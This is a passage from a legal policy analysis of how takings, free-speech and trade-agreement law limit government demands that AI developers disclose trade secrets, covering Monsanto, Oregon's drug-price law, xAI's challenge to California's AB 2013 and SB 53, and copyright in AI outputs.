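A company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it in the US, and must support its application with data on how the product affects people and the environment. According to the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. Developing a promising pesticide typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and a company could wait 14 to 22 years for any return.

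Monsanto objected to two things the EPA could do with the data. The EPA could rely on them when a rival applied to register a similar product, which saved the rival from repeating the tests. It could also release them to the public. Congress changed the rules on both in 1972 and 1978, so the outcome depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

| Date of submission | Rules at the time | Could use or release be a taking? |
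|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No rule on the secrecy of health and safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not release trade secrets or use them for a rival without consent | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could use the data for rivals after a set period and release most safety data | No |

The 1978 rules gave a company 10 years of exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient. After that, a rival could rely on the data if it offered to pay, and after 15 years it could do so for free. If the two companies could not agree on a price, either could demand binding arbitration. The public could obtain safety data at any time, but the EPA generally had to keep manufacturing processes secret. It also could not give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent.

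### Why the promise of secrecy mattered

The Court first held that trade secrets count as property under the Constitution if state law treats them as property, as Missouri's did. It then asked whether the EPA would upset Monsanto's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", roughly what the company could fairly count on when it spent the money. From October 1978, Monsanto knew what the EPA could do with its data. Between 1972 and 1978, however, the government had explicitly guaranteed secrecy, and Monsanto was entitled to rely on that guarantee.

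The harder case was the period before 1972, when a general federal statute made it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. The Court did not regard this statute as a promise to Monsanto. It reasoned that a company in an industry that had long worried the public should have expected that Congress might later allow disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, arguing that a criminal ban gave companies at least as much assurance as the 1972 rule, which mostly carried no penalty. Her objection is strong, because a company that read the law in 1971 would have found nothing that let the government publish its data.

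Monsanto had not yet proved a taking, even for data from 1972 to 1978. The data had to be trade secrets under Missouri law, and Monsanto had to have labeled them as such when it submitted them. If arbitration made a rival pay Monsanto for the full market value the data lost, the government would owe nothing. Arbitration did not cover release to the public, but Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards, though it could not stop the EPA from acting in the meantime.

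The U.S. Supreme Court also limited claims to the advantage a company loses over its rivals. If the data reveal harmful side effects and customers stop buying the product, that loss is not a taking. Suppose a law makes an AI developer publish test results that would be worth $5 million to its rivals, and customers cancel $200 million in contracts because the results show that its model gives dangerous medical advice. The developer could claim at most $5 million. The government wouldn't have to pay for the canceled contracts, which are probably what a developer with bad results fears most.

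The EPA also argued that federal pesticide law overrode any property rights Monsanto had under Missouri law. The Court rejected this argument because it would let Congress avoid paying for property by first abolishing the owner's rights. A law that ended trade secret protection for AI developers unless they met a new safety standard would face the same objection, at least for secrets they already had.

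### Registration as a voluntary exchange

Monsanto also relied on the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which limits the government's power to require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. It argued that the EPA was making it surrender its property to get a registration. The Court replied that Monsanto had a choice. If a company knows the terms and they are "rationally related to a legitimate Government interest", submitting data in return for the right to sell a pesticide "can hardly be called a taking". A company that valued its secrets more than the US market could sell the product only abroad. Monsanto had kept submitting data after 1978.

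Monsanto had to reveal its data or leave the largest market, so it is a stretch to call its disclosure voluntary. The case for calling disclosure voluntary is stronger when the government offers something a company can do without. For example, an AI developer deciding whether to accept the RISE Act's immunity would have a much freer choice than Monsanto had. If it turned down the immunity to protect its secrets, it could still sell its product and would face the same lawsuits as before.

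### Two tests for a taking

Courts have two main tests for whether a regulation takes property. Under the total-loss rule, which the Supreme Court set out in a 1992 case about beachfront land, a regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of property is automatically a taking. If some value remains, courts use a test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 case, and weigh three factors:

- how much the regulation reduces the property's value
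- how far it upsets the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations
- whether it resembles a seizure of property or an ordinary regulation that spreads costs and benefits across society.

In *Monsanto*, the Court used these factors but decided most of the case on expectations alone.

The choice of test matters because publication can destroy a trade secret completely. Suppose a developer has a secret method of preparing training data worth $50 million, and a new law makes it publish the method. Under the total-loss rule, the government owes $50 million, however good its reasons. Under *Penn Central*, the government can argue against paying on the grounds that the developer knew the rules before it invested, or that the public badly needed the information.

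The strongest precedent for companies is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. Musser describes it as the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, so later courts have no agreed reasoning to follow. One thought the total-loss rule applied because publication would destroy the companies' property. The other thought that rule covered only land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

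One way to reconcile the tobacco case with *Monsanto* is by the kind of information the government demanded. Monsanto had to reveal how its product affected people and the environment, but the EPA generally kept its manufacturing processes secret, whereas Massachusetts demanded the cigarette recipe. An AI developer's test results are closer to Monsanto's safety data, while its model weights or detailed training method are closer to the recipe. The courts have not adopted this distinction as a rule, but it suggests that requiring developers to disclose weights or training methods is legally riskier than requiring them to disclose test results.

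The same appeals court was less protective in 2005, when it upheld a Maine law requiring pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers and employers, to disclose conflicts of interest and some financial information to their clients. The court thought the companies should have expected such a requirement in an industry as heavily regulated as healthcare.

### Is permission to sell a government benefit?

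The Supreme Court has since rejected an argument very similar to the one it accepted in *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal program required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The government argued that the growers got a benefit in return because they could sell the rest, but the Court did not accept that this was a voluntary exchange. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about allowing companies to sell hazardous substances on condition that they disclosed information about the hazards.

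*Horne* could help an AI developer that challenges a disclosure law. The US does not generally require a license to release an AI model, so a developer could argue that selling one, like selling raisins, is an ordinary freedom rather than a government benefit. But if the law requires only information about dangers, the government can answer that *Horne* did not change the law on this kind of condition. The developer's argument is stronger if the law requires commercially valuable information that has little to do with safety.

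Four cases about land suggest how courts might restrict such conditions. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if the public could walk across their beach. The Court said that building on one's own land, unlike Monsanto's registration, was not a government benefit. The Court required a close connection between the condition and the problem the building would cause. *Dolan* (1994) added that the burden must be roughly proportional to the problem. *Koontz* (2013) applied these requirements to demands for money, and *Sheetz* (2024) applied them to conditions that legislators write into general laws.

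If courts extended these requirements to trade secrets, a developer could still have to submit its test results for biological weapons risks, because the information is closely connected to the danger. A requirement that the developer publish its whole training method might fail if a regulator could assess the danger from the test results alone. The government would have to justify the amount of information it demanded, whereas *Monsanto* requires only a rational connection to a legitimate interest. But all four cases concern land, and none overruled *Monsanto*.

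### Oregon's drug-price law

The most important recent case on trade secrets and disclosure is about drug prices. Under a 2018 Oregon law, a drug company must file a report if a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price rose by 10% or more in the previous year. The report includes the company's costs, revenue and profit from the drug, and the factors that contributed to the increase. A state agency publishes the reports but must leave out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure.

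Companies had used the trade secret exemption to claim 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports by May 2020. By December 2023 the total had passed 10,500, according to their trade association, PhRMA. The agency had not published any of them by the time of the appeal. PhRMA sued anyway, arguing that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking and that the reporting requirement violated the First Amendment.

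A district judge agreed with PhRMA on both points in 2024, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The appeals court rejected the total-loss rule because *Monsanto* had used the *Penn Central* factors, the rule may apply only to land, and publication might not destroy all of a secret's value. For example, if the secret is a compilation of data, Oregon might publish only part of it.

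The court then found that none of the three *Penn Central* factors helped PhRMA:

- Drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry, and Oregon has allowed the disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest for decades. The 2018 law itself warned companies that this could happen.
- The financial loss would depend on which secret the agency published and how much of it.
- The law is an ordinary regulation and not a physical seizure, and the agency has to find a public interest before it publishes a secret.

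The district judge had thought *Monsanto* did not apply because Oregon gave companies nothing in return for their information. The Ninth Circuit replied that the companies got access to a regulated market, as Monsanto had, and could stop selling in Oregon if they valued their secrets more than that access. This stretches the idea of an exchange, because Monsanto needed the EPA's approval to sell its pesticide, while Oregon was not approving any drugs. If access to a state's market counts as a benefit whenever the industry is heavily regulated, a state can describe almost any disclosure rule for such an industry as a voluntary exchange.

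PhRMA also made its case harder by challenging the exception before the agency had used it. It had to show that every possible disclosure would be a taking, so one plausible example of a disclosure that wasn't a taking was enough to defeat its claim. The decision leaves open a later claim by a company whose most valuable secret Oregon had published on its website. That company would have a better case, because a court could examine what it had lost and why the state had published the secret.

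### Can a government make a company explain itself?

The free speech claim raised a different problem. Courts are most suspicious of laws that make people express a particular message, and they usually strike such laws down. Courts give the government more freedom to regulate commercial speech, such as advertising and product information.

The majority treated Oregon's reports as commercial speech because they concern the prices and costs of specific products. It upheld the requirement under an intermediate test, which asks whether a law directly advances a substantial public interest without restricting or requiring much more speech than necessary. Oregon wanted buyers to know more when they negotiate prices, and it is a large buyer itself, having spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on drugs for people in its public health programs. The law also burdened companies less than a required warning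 in their advertisements would have, because the state published the information and companies could still say what they liked to customers.

Judge Carlos Bea dissented from the free speech ruling. He thought Oregon could require companies to disclose basic facts such as prices and sales revenue, but not to explain their pricing strategy. Someone who buys a Ford pickup does not expect the dealer to reveal Ford's internal estimates of how competitors will price their trucks. Bea would have applied the strictest test to the explanation requirement, and Oregon did not claim that the requirement could pass it. While the appeal was pending, the state amended its regulation to make the detailed explanation voluntary, although the statute still requires companies to report the factors behind a price increase.

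Bea agreed that PhRMA should lose on its takings claim, but only because Oregon's public-interest exception was so old. That reason is much narrower than the majority's, and it would not help a state that had only recently written such an exception for AI developers.

The Ninth Circuit had applied the strictest test to two earlier California laws. One required social media companies to report whether and how they defined content such as hate speech and disinformation. The other required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children. The majority considered those laws different because they made companies give opinions on controversial political questions. It would have preferred to treat most reports to the government as routine regulation unless they required such opinions, but it could decide the case without settling this.

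An AI law is therefore safer from legal challenge if it requires developers to disclose facts about a particular model, such as which tests they ran and how often the model failed them. A law that made developers explain which political views they consider extremist would be much easier to challenge. Many safety reports fall between the two. A developer's judgment that its model poses an acceptable risk is an opinion, but it concerns the developer's own product, and the developer can support it with test results. Bea's dissent shows how a judge might accept a duty to disclose the results but not a duty to explain why the developer decided to release the model.

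### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take it in February 2026. The case is now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, after the official who runs Oregon's agency. The U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026), shows that Oregon at first declined to respond and that the Court then requested a response. It also lists a brief from xAI, which is separately challenging a California law on disclosing training data.

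According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), PhRMA raises a free speech question and a takings question, which is whether companies in highly regulated industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations about their trade secrets. The takings question overstates the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The court said that regulation weakens a company's expectations, but that they also depend on the secret and the public interest involved. The Supreme Court could answer no to PhRMA's question and still uphold Oregon's law on the ground that companies had plenty of warning.

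On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case, as Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports. They do this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they get each term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan 2026). The request suggests they were taking the petition seriously, but it doesn't indicate how they would rule.

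Morgan, who works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that sides with PhRMA, compares the harm from Oregon's law to corporate espionage. That comparison is hard to accept because the agency had not published any claimed secrets by the time of the appeal. Morgan's broader worry is more persuasive. If a state can require companies to disclose any information that buyers might find useful, it could demand such disclosures from any industry that becomes unpopular enough. Even AI developers with good safety practices have reason to fear this.

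A ruling on highly regulated industries might have little effect on AI. Drug companies have faced federal regulation since 1906, but frontier developers have been subject to specific safety laws for only a few years. A state could more easily show that developers had clear warning of a particular disclosure rule than that their whole industry should always have expected one. A ruling that clear warning is not enough would therefore threaten AI disclosure laws more.

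### How to draft a disclosure law for AI

Several of these cases depended on how legislators had written the law, which is why Musser advises against promising developers permanent secrecy. An AI law should also state whether and when the government may publish what developers submit. Some scholars think a takings claim fails if the government never promised secrecy. Others think that requiring a company to give up its trade secrets to get a license is an unconstitutional condition even without such a promise.

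Refusing any promise of secrecy would give developers a reason to write down less and reveal as little as the law allows. Drawing on the 1978 pesticide rules, legislators could compromise by reserving the right to publish safety test results while protecting model weights and training methods, except when disclosure is necessary to prevent serious harm. If they later break a promise to protect information, the government should expect to pay compensation.

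Musser also recommends giving developers a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration. The tobacco law had no such process, and the court struck it down entirely. With a compensation process, a court is less likely to block the whole law, and the dispute becomes about money. This matters especially for states, because the federal statute that let Monsanto seek compensation covers only claims against the federal government.

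The pesticide system would be difficult to copy in full, however. When the EPA uses one company's data to approve a rival's product, the rival benefits and can pay for it. But everybody benefits when a government publishes a secret, so no particular party owes compensation, and pesticide law provides none for publication. A state that published an AI training method worth $50 million might have to pay the whole sum itself, so it should first make sure that publication is necessary.

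If a developer sues, the government may have other defenses. Courts sometimes excuse the government from paying for property it takes in an emergency, and they have traditionally given states more freedom to protect public health. Musser thinks a duty to share information about safety testing might qualify, but no court has decided this for AI. An emergency defense would be more convincing for a specific, urgent danger than for a report that every developer must file once a year.

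The numerical performance standards that Musser suggests as an alternative to disclosure would avoid most of these problems. A regulator could, for example, set a maximum rate at which a model gives useful help with nerve agents in a standard test. Developers might prefer such a rule. But somebody has to design a good test and choose the limit. For dangers that nobody can yet measure reliably, a regulator will need information from developers before it can write a sensible performance rule.

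## Trade secrets in AI: California's disclosure laws and xAI's challenge

California has mostly required AI developers to disclose information instead of setting performance limits. Of its two main disclosure laws, AB 2013 makes developers publish a summary of their training data, with no exception for trade secrets, while SB 53 makes frontier developers publish safety documents but lets them redact trade secrets. xAI is asking the federal courts to block AB 2013, and the ruling could affect SB 53 and similar laws in other states.

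### What the two laws make developers publish

AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. The summary must cover twelve topics, which Popular AI (2026) goes through in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* They include the data's sources or owners, the number and kind of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material. The developer must also say whether and why it cleaned the data, when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic (artificially generated) data.

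AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, aircraft or national defense. But it doesn't let developers withhold information because it is a trade secret (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). The law sets no penalty, so California would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law to enforce it.

The summaries have revealed little so far. OpenAI's summary groups its training data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. An illustrator can't tell from it whether OpenAI trained a model on a particular drawing, and a rival can't learn much from it. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law modest on its face.

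The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, thinks the law could also help with safety. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people build biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless they know something about the data. That is a good reason to want the information, but AB 2013 may not provide it, because a developer can probably comply by saying that it filtered out harmful material, without saying what it removed or how well the filter worked.

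SB 53, which took effect on the same day, addresses safety more directly. The largest frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

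Hattingh warns that exempting trade secrets creates its own problems, most obviously that the developer decides what is secret and no agency has to compare the published document with the full one. A developer could black out a bad test result as a trade secret, and readers would have no way to tell. Drug companies in Oregon claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets under a similar exemption, so there is reason to expect overuse.

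### xAI's property claim

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and posted a short summary of its training data the next day. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources of its data, the amount it uses and its methods of cleaning them are all trade secrets. Many developers might train a legal model on the courts' own websites, for example, but one that also found less obvious sources would have an advantage until its rivals learned what they were.

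xAI's boldest argument is that AB 2013 takes its property automatically, whatever the law's benefits, because owning a trade secret means being able to exclude others from it. The company relies on a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter their land. Hattingh knows of no case in which this kind of argument has succeeded for trade secrets. It also fits them awkwardly, since publication destroys a secret instead of handing control of it to someone else.

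xAI's fallback is the *Penn Central* test, under which its expectations matter. It began developing models in early 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced. It had already released Grok-1 and Grok-2 when the governor signed the bill in September 2024, so for those models it can't avoid disclosure by staying out of the California market. Its argument is weaker for data it gathered after that, because by then it knew the rules, as Monsanto did from 1978. Even for the older data, xAI can point only to general trade secret statutes, and the Supreme Court didn't treat a general statute as a promise of secrecy to Monsanto.

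Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026, without settling most of these questions. xAI had not identified specific secrets that the law would make it reveal. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI admitted in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) notes that he accepted that datasets and details about them could in theory be trade secrets. xAI may therefore do better with more specific evidence.

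Requiring a company to describe a secret in order to protect it is less unfair than it might seem, because courts can let the company file the details under seal. xAI itself cites a court order protecting OpenAI's training data in another lawsuit. The harder problem for xAI is that the law doesn't ask for the details that make its secrets valuable. If it has invented a better way to filter web pages, for example, it can report that it filters them to improve quality without explaining the method.

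xAI also argued that the law is too vague, because it defines neither "dataset" nor "data point" and a company can't know whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages. The judge observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. The complaint about length is more reasonable, since a developer that fears a lawsuit may publish more than the law requires. For now, though, the vagueness helps developers, who can begin with a short summary and see whether the state objects.

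### Which free-speech test applies?

xAI came closest to winning on free speech. The judge found a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually succeed, which is less than the likelihood needed for an injunction. The outcome depends heavily on which of three tests the courts use:

| Test | What California must show | Who favors it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI |
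| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The trial judge |
| *Zauderer* | The law requires factual, uncontroversial information, is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

Both of the easier tests apply to commercial speech. *Central Hudson* (1980) was about a ban on advertising by electric utilities. *Zauderer* (1985) was about a rule requiring lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" to mention that clients who lost might still owe court costs. Disclosure rules are treated more leniently mainly because they give customers more information, while bans withhold it. PPC Land wrongly calls *Zauderer* the stricter test.

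California's best argument is that AB 2013 works like a list of ingredients. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, points out that companies often have to publish facts they would rather hide, such as a drug's side effects. xAI writes its own summary and can add any explanation it likes, so the state doesn't dictate its wording. The brief also says that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients at a February hearing while arguing that the data were trade secrets. California's attorney general calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech group, also supports a relaxed test for accurate information about products in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

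xAI's best reply is that the ingredients of a model tell its users very little. Someone with a nut allergy knows what to do with a list of ingredients, but few people can predict how a chatbot will behave from the number of data points in its training set. Published test results would tell them more and give less away to rivals, so California may be demanding more than it needs. The law even covers old models that hardly anyone uses. This argument matters most under *Central Hudson*, and the judge said there was too little evidence yet to decide whether AB 2013 goes too far. He was not persuaded by xAI's broader claim that no consumer could make use of the information. A school choosing a tutoring system, for example, might well want to know whether the developer trained it on children's personal data.

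Under Ninth Circuit precedent, California has the better case on most of the twelve topics. The court has held that *Zauderer* is not limited to preventing deception. The questions about purpose are harder to defend, because developers must explain how their data serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true if they remove duplicates, but less so if they filter out political claims they consider false.

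The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Morgan raises the same worry about Oregon's drug-price law, and California needs a good answer. The court had not ruled by November 28. It will decide only whether to block the law temporarily, and developers must keep complying in the meantime.

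The Supreme Court could also change the rules. PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, wants it to review the Ninth Circuit's *Stolfi* decision, which the trial judge relied on in treating AB 2013 as a regulation of commercial speech. In its reply brief, PhRMA (2026) argues that the Ninth Circuit now treats any compelled disclosure of "product-specific" information as commercial speech. California's supporters answer that AB 2013 would survive under older Ninth Circuit decisions even without *Stolfi*.

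Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says a broad ruling for xAI could weaken SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. Hattingh thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer than AB 2013 from xAI's kind of challenge, because they exempt trade secrets and aim to prevent catastrophes. But SB 53 may be more vulnerable than AB 2013 to a free speech challenge, because a safety framework contains more of the developer's own judgment. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) describes a January 2026 hearing on California's climate disclosure laws, where Ninth Circuit judges looked for the line between factual data and narrative that depends on a company's judgment.

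### Taking away the right to sue for theft

AB 2013 is ordinary regulation, not a conditional privilege, because every developer must publish the same information and good safety practices don't exempt anyone. A government could instead make trade secret protection depend on compliance. The strongest version short of publishing the secrets would bar a developer that broke a safety law from suing anyone who stole them. No legislator appears to have proposed this.

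Losing the right to sue is very different from losing the right to redact documents or having to publish a secret:

| Measure | Who learns the secret | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over redactions | A regulator, and the public if the regulator rejects the redaction | Yes, until something is published |
| Loss of the right to sue | Nobody, unless someone steals it | Yes, except for thefts in the meantime |
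| Forced publication | Everyone | No |

Only Congress could effectively withdraw the right to sue over stolen trade secrets. Companies can sue under state law or under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, so if California withdrew its own remedy, a developer could still use the federal one. Congress would have to suspend both remedies, and it might then have to compensate developers for secrets they already owned. Trade agreements could be another obstacle.

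The threat of losing the right to sue over stolen trade secrets would put pressure on developers, but partly by encouraging theft. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year that a rival will steal a training method, and the theft would cost it $200 million. If it can recover half of that on average by suing, its expected loss is $5 million a year. Now suppose it can't sue, and the chance of theft doubles to 10% because rivals have less to fear. Its expected loss rises to $20 million a year. The sanction therefore costs the developer $15 million a year, $10 million of which comes from additional thefts.

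If the stolen secret is a set of model weights, the theft may harm the public too. A thief can remove the safeguards that stop the model from giving advice on weapons, then distribute copies that the original developer can't monitor or shut down. Withdrawing trade secret protection from developers that break safety rules would make this more likely, even though the law is meant to make AI safer.

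The sanction's effect on theft would depend on the thief. Foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs probably don't worry much about civil lawsuits. Rival companies and departing employees have more to lose from them, but they would still face criminal prosecution if Congress left the criminal law unchanged. A developer might also respond to the sanction by improving its security, but it is hard to know whether that would outweigh the greater temptation to steal.

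The right to sue over trade secret theft may be worth less to developers than the value of their secrets suggests. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A developer that expects to lose such cases has less reason to fear losing the right to bring them. The right could still deter some thefts, but nobody can count how many it prevents.

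Congress could make the sanction less dangerous by withdrawing only money damages. Courts could still order a thief to stop using stolen weights and delete every copy. A rival that risked only losing what it took would have less reason not to steal, but a court could at least limit the harm.

Another option is to make the developer comply before it can sue. Similarly, owners of American works generally have to register their copyrights before suing for infringement. A developer that had missed a safety report could file it and then sue, even over an earlier theft. This would deter thieves better than a permanent bar, because they couldn't count on the developer staying in breach. The delay should not apply to emergency court orders, since a thief could copy the weights long before the developer finished months of overdue testing.

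### Why forced publication is worse

A government can refund a fine or restore the right to sue, but it can't undo the publication of a trade secret. If a court later found that the developer had broken no rule, it could award only money. Courts often pause a law when obeying it would cause harm they can't repair later, so developers could probably delay publication for years.

A stronger objection is that publishing a model's weights as a penalty could endanger the public, and the danger could grow with the severity of the violation. If a developer skips the required tests for biological weapons risk and the government publishes its model weights in response, everyone has access to a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

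Publishing training methods could help less careful developers build similar models. Safety test results can also contain dangerous details. It is usually safe to report that a model gave useful help with nerve agents in 12% of attempts, but not to publish the prompts that worked or the model's answers.

### Control over redactions as a milder sanction

A developer that can no longer decide what to redact keeps its secrets and can still sue thieves. It only loses the power to judge for itself what the public may see. A law could build on SB 53 in the following way:

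1. Developers redact their safety documents on their own judgment and send the full versions to a regulator in confidence.
2. The regulator checks a sample.
3. A developer that has made unjustified redactions, or broken another safety duty, needs approval for every redaction over the next two years.
4. If the regulator rejects a redaction, the developer can appeal to a court before anything becomes public.
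5. After two years of compliance, the developer gets its discretion back.

The regulator also needs a standard for deciding which redactions to allow. The RISE Act would allow them only for trade secrets unrelated to safety. That rule is too strict on its own, because the prompts in the nerve agent example are related to safety but should stay secret. A better rule would make developers publish results and known failures but let them withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal how they train their models. Spies would want the full documents, so these should never include model weights.

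This sanction hurts a developer most if it has been hiding bad results. A developer with good reasons for its redactions would face some delay and paperwork but would probably get most of them approved. A takings claim is also less likely to succeed, because the regulator keeps the documents confidential and the developer can go to court before it loses a secret.

The regulator would need staff who can tell a valuable training method from an embarrassing test result. The law would also have to specify what the documents must contain, or developers might write less down. This sanction would have little effect on a developer that never ran the tests, because the developer would have no results to redact.

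## Copyright in AI outputs and the limits set by trade agreements

A law that stopped unsafe AI developers from suing over stolen trade secrets could violate trade agreements as well as the US Constitution. The same agreements limit what a government can demand in return for copyright. In 2009 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on a fairly similar law, finding that China had broken the rules by denying copyright to works it had banned. A rule that denied copyright to the outputs of uncertified AI models would have the same problem, but only for outputs that the agreements require countries to protect, and many AI outputs have no copyright to begin with.

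### How much copyright is there to withdraw?

US courts have so far upheld the requirement that a copyrighted work have a human author. Computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own, and the Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and on March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The justices could still take up the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*).

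Thaler's case was easy because he said no human had created the picture. Most people who use AI, however, give it instructions, sometimes very detailed ones. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) says that copyright covers an output only if a person determined enough of its expression. A person can do this by creatively arranging or modifying the output, but not by writing prompts alone. The office limited its view of prompts to "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025), so it could change that view if tools give users more control.

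The artist Jason Allen is challenging the office's position in court. He used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and says he wrote more than 600 prompts. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

British law is more generous and since 1988 has given 50 years of copyright to works that a computer generates with no human author. The right belongs to whoever made the arrangements needed to create the work, which for a chatbot usually means the person who typed the prompt, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. But the rule applies only to "original" works, and courts now define originality as an author's own intellectual creation, so it isn't clear how a work with no human author could qualify.

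In March 2026 the government proposed removing this protection after finding little evidence that anyone uses it. In October the chair of the House of Commons culture committee wrote that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright (*AI and copyright*, House of Commons, 2026), so the 1988 rule appears to remain in force. Even if the rule were removed, AI-generated music and video would keep the separate British protection for recordings and films, which doesn't depend on human creativity.

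Chinese courts have protected some AI-assisted images. In one case, a man shared an AI-generated picture online and another person reposted it. The court found infringement because the first man had determined details of the picture through his prompts. That ruling goes further than the US Copyright Office would. In another case, the plaintiff had edited an AI image with other software and won compensation from two businesses that used it without permission.

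### Customers would lose more than developers

Developers' terms of service usually give users whatever rights exist in the outputs. OpenAI told the UK government that ending British copyright protection for computer-generated works would not affect the company, because it does not claim copyright in its systems' outputs. If a government withdrew copyright from an unsafe model's outputs, the immediate losers would therefore be its users.

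A game studio might pay $100,000 a year for an image generator, edit the images heavily, and earn $3 million a year from its exclusive rights in them. If the model loses its certificate and that income halves, the studio loses $1.5 million a year, while the developer loses at most the $100,000 subscription. The studio can switch to a certified model for future work, but it can't change which model made its existing images. A fair rule would therefore apply only to works made after the model lost its certificate.

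The threat could still pressure a developer that sells mainly to studios, publishers and advertising agencies. It would have little effect on one whose customers want medical advice or help with spreadsheets and don't care about owning the answers. The UK government notes that the US and China attract more AI investment than the UK, though neither has a special right in computer-generated works. Many other things affect investment, but this suggests that developers can do without such a right.

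Courts would also have to determine which model produced a work. Anyone accused of copying a picture would have a reason to argue that it came from an uncertified model, and the picture's owner would have a reason to hide which model was used. A developer's poor safety practices would often benefit someone who had copied the work of one of its customers.

### The WTO case against China

The WTO agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, sets minimum standards for copyright, patents, trade secrets and similar rights. It requires members to follow most of the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty dating from 1886. Under Berne, each country must give foreign authors certain exclusive rights, such as the right to decide who may copy or translate their work.

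China's copyright law provided that works whose publication or dissemination was illegal "shall not be protected by this Law". Films and DVDs needed approval from government censors before release. The United States complained that if a Hollywood film failed this review, pirates could sell it and the studio could not enforce its copyright against them.

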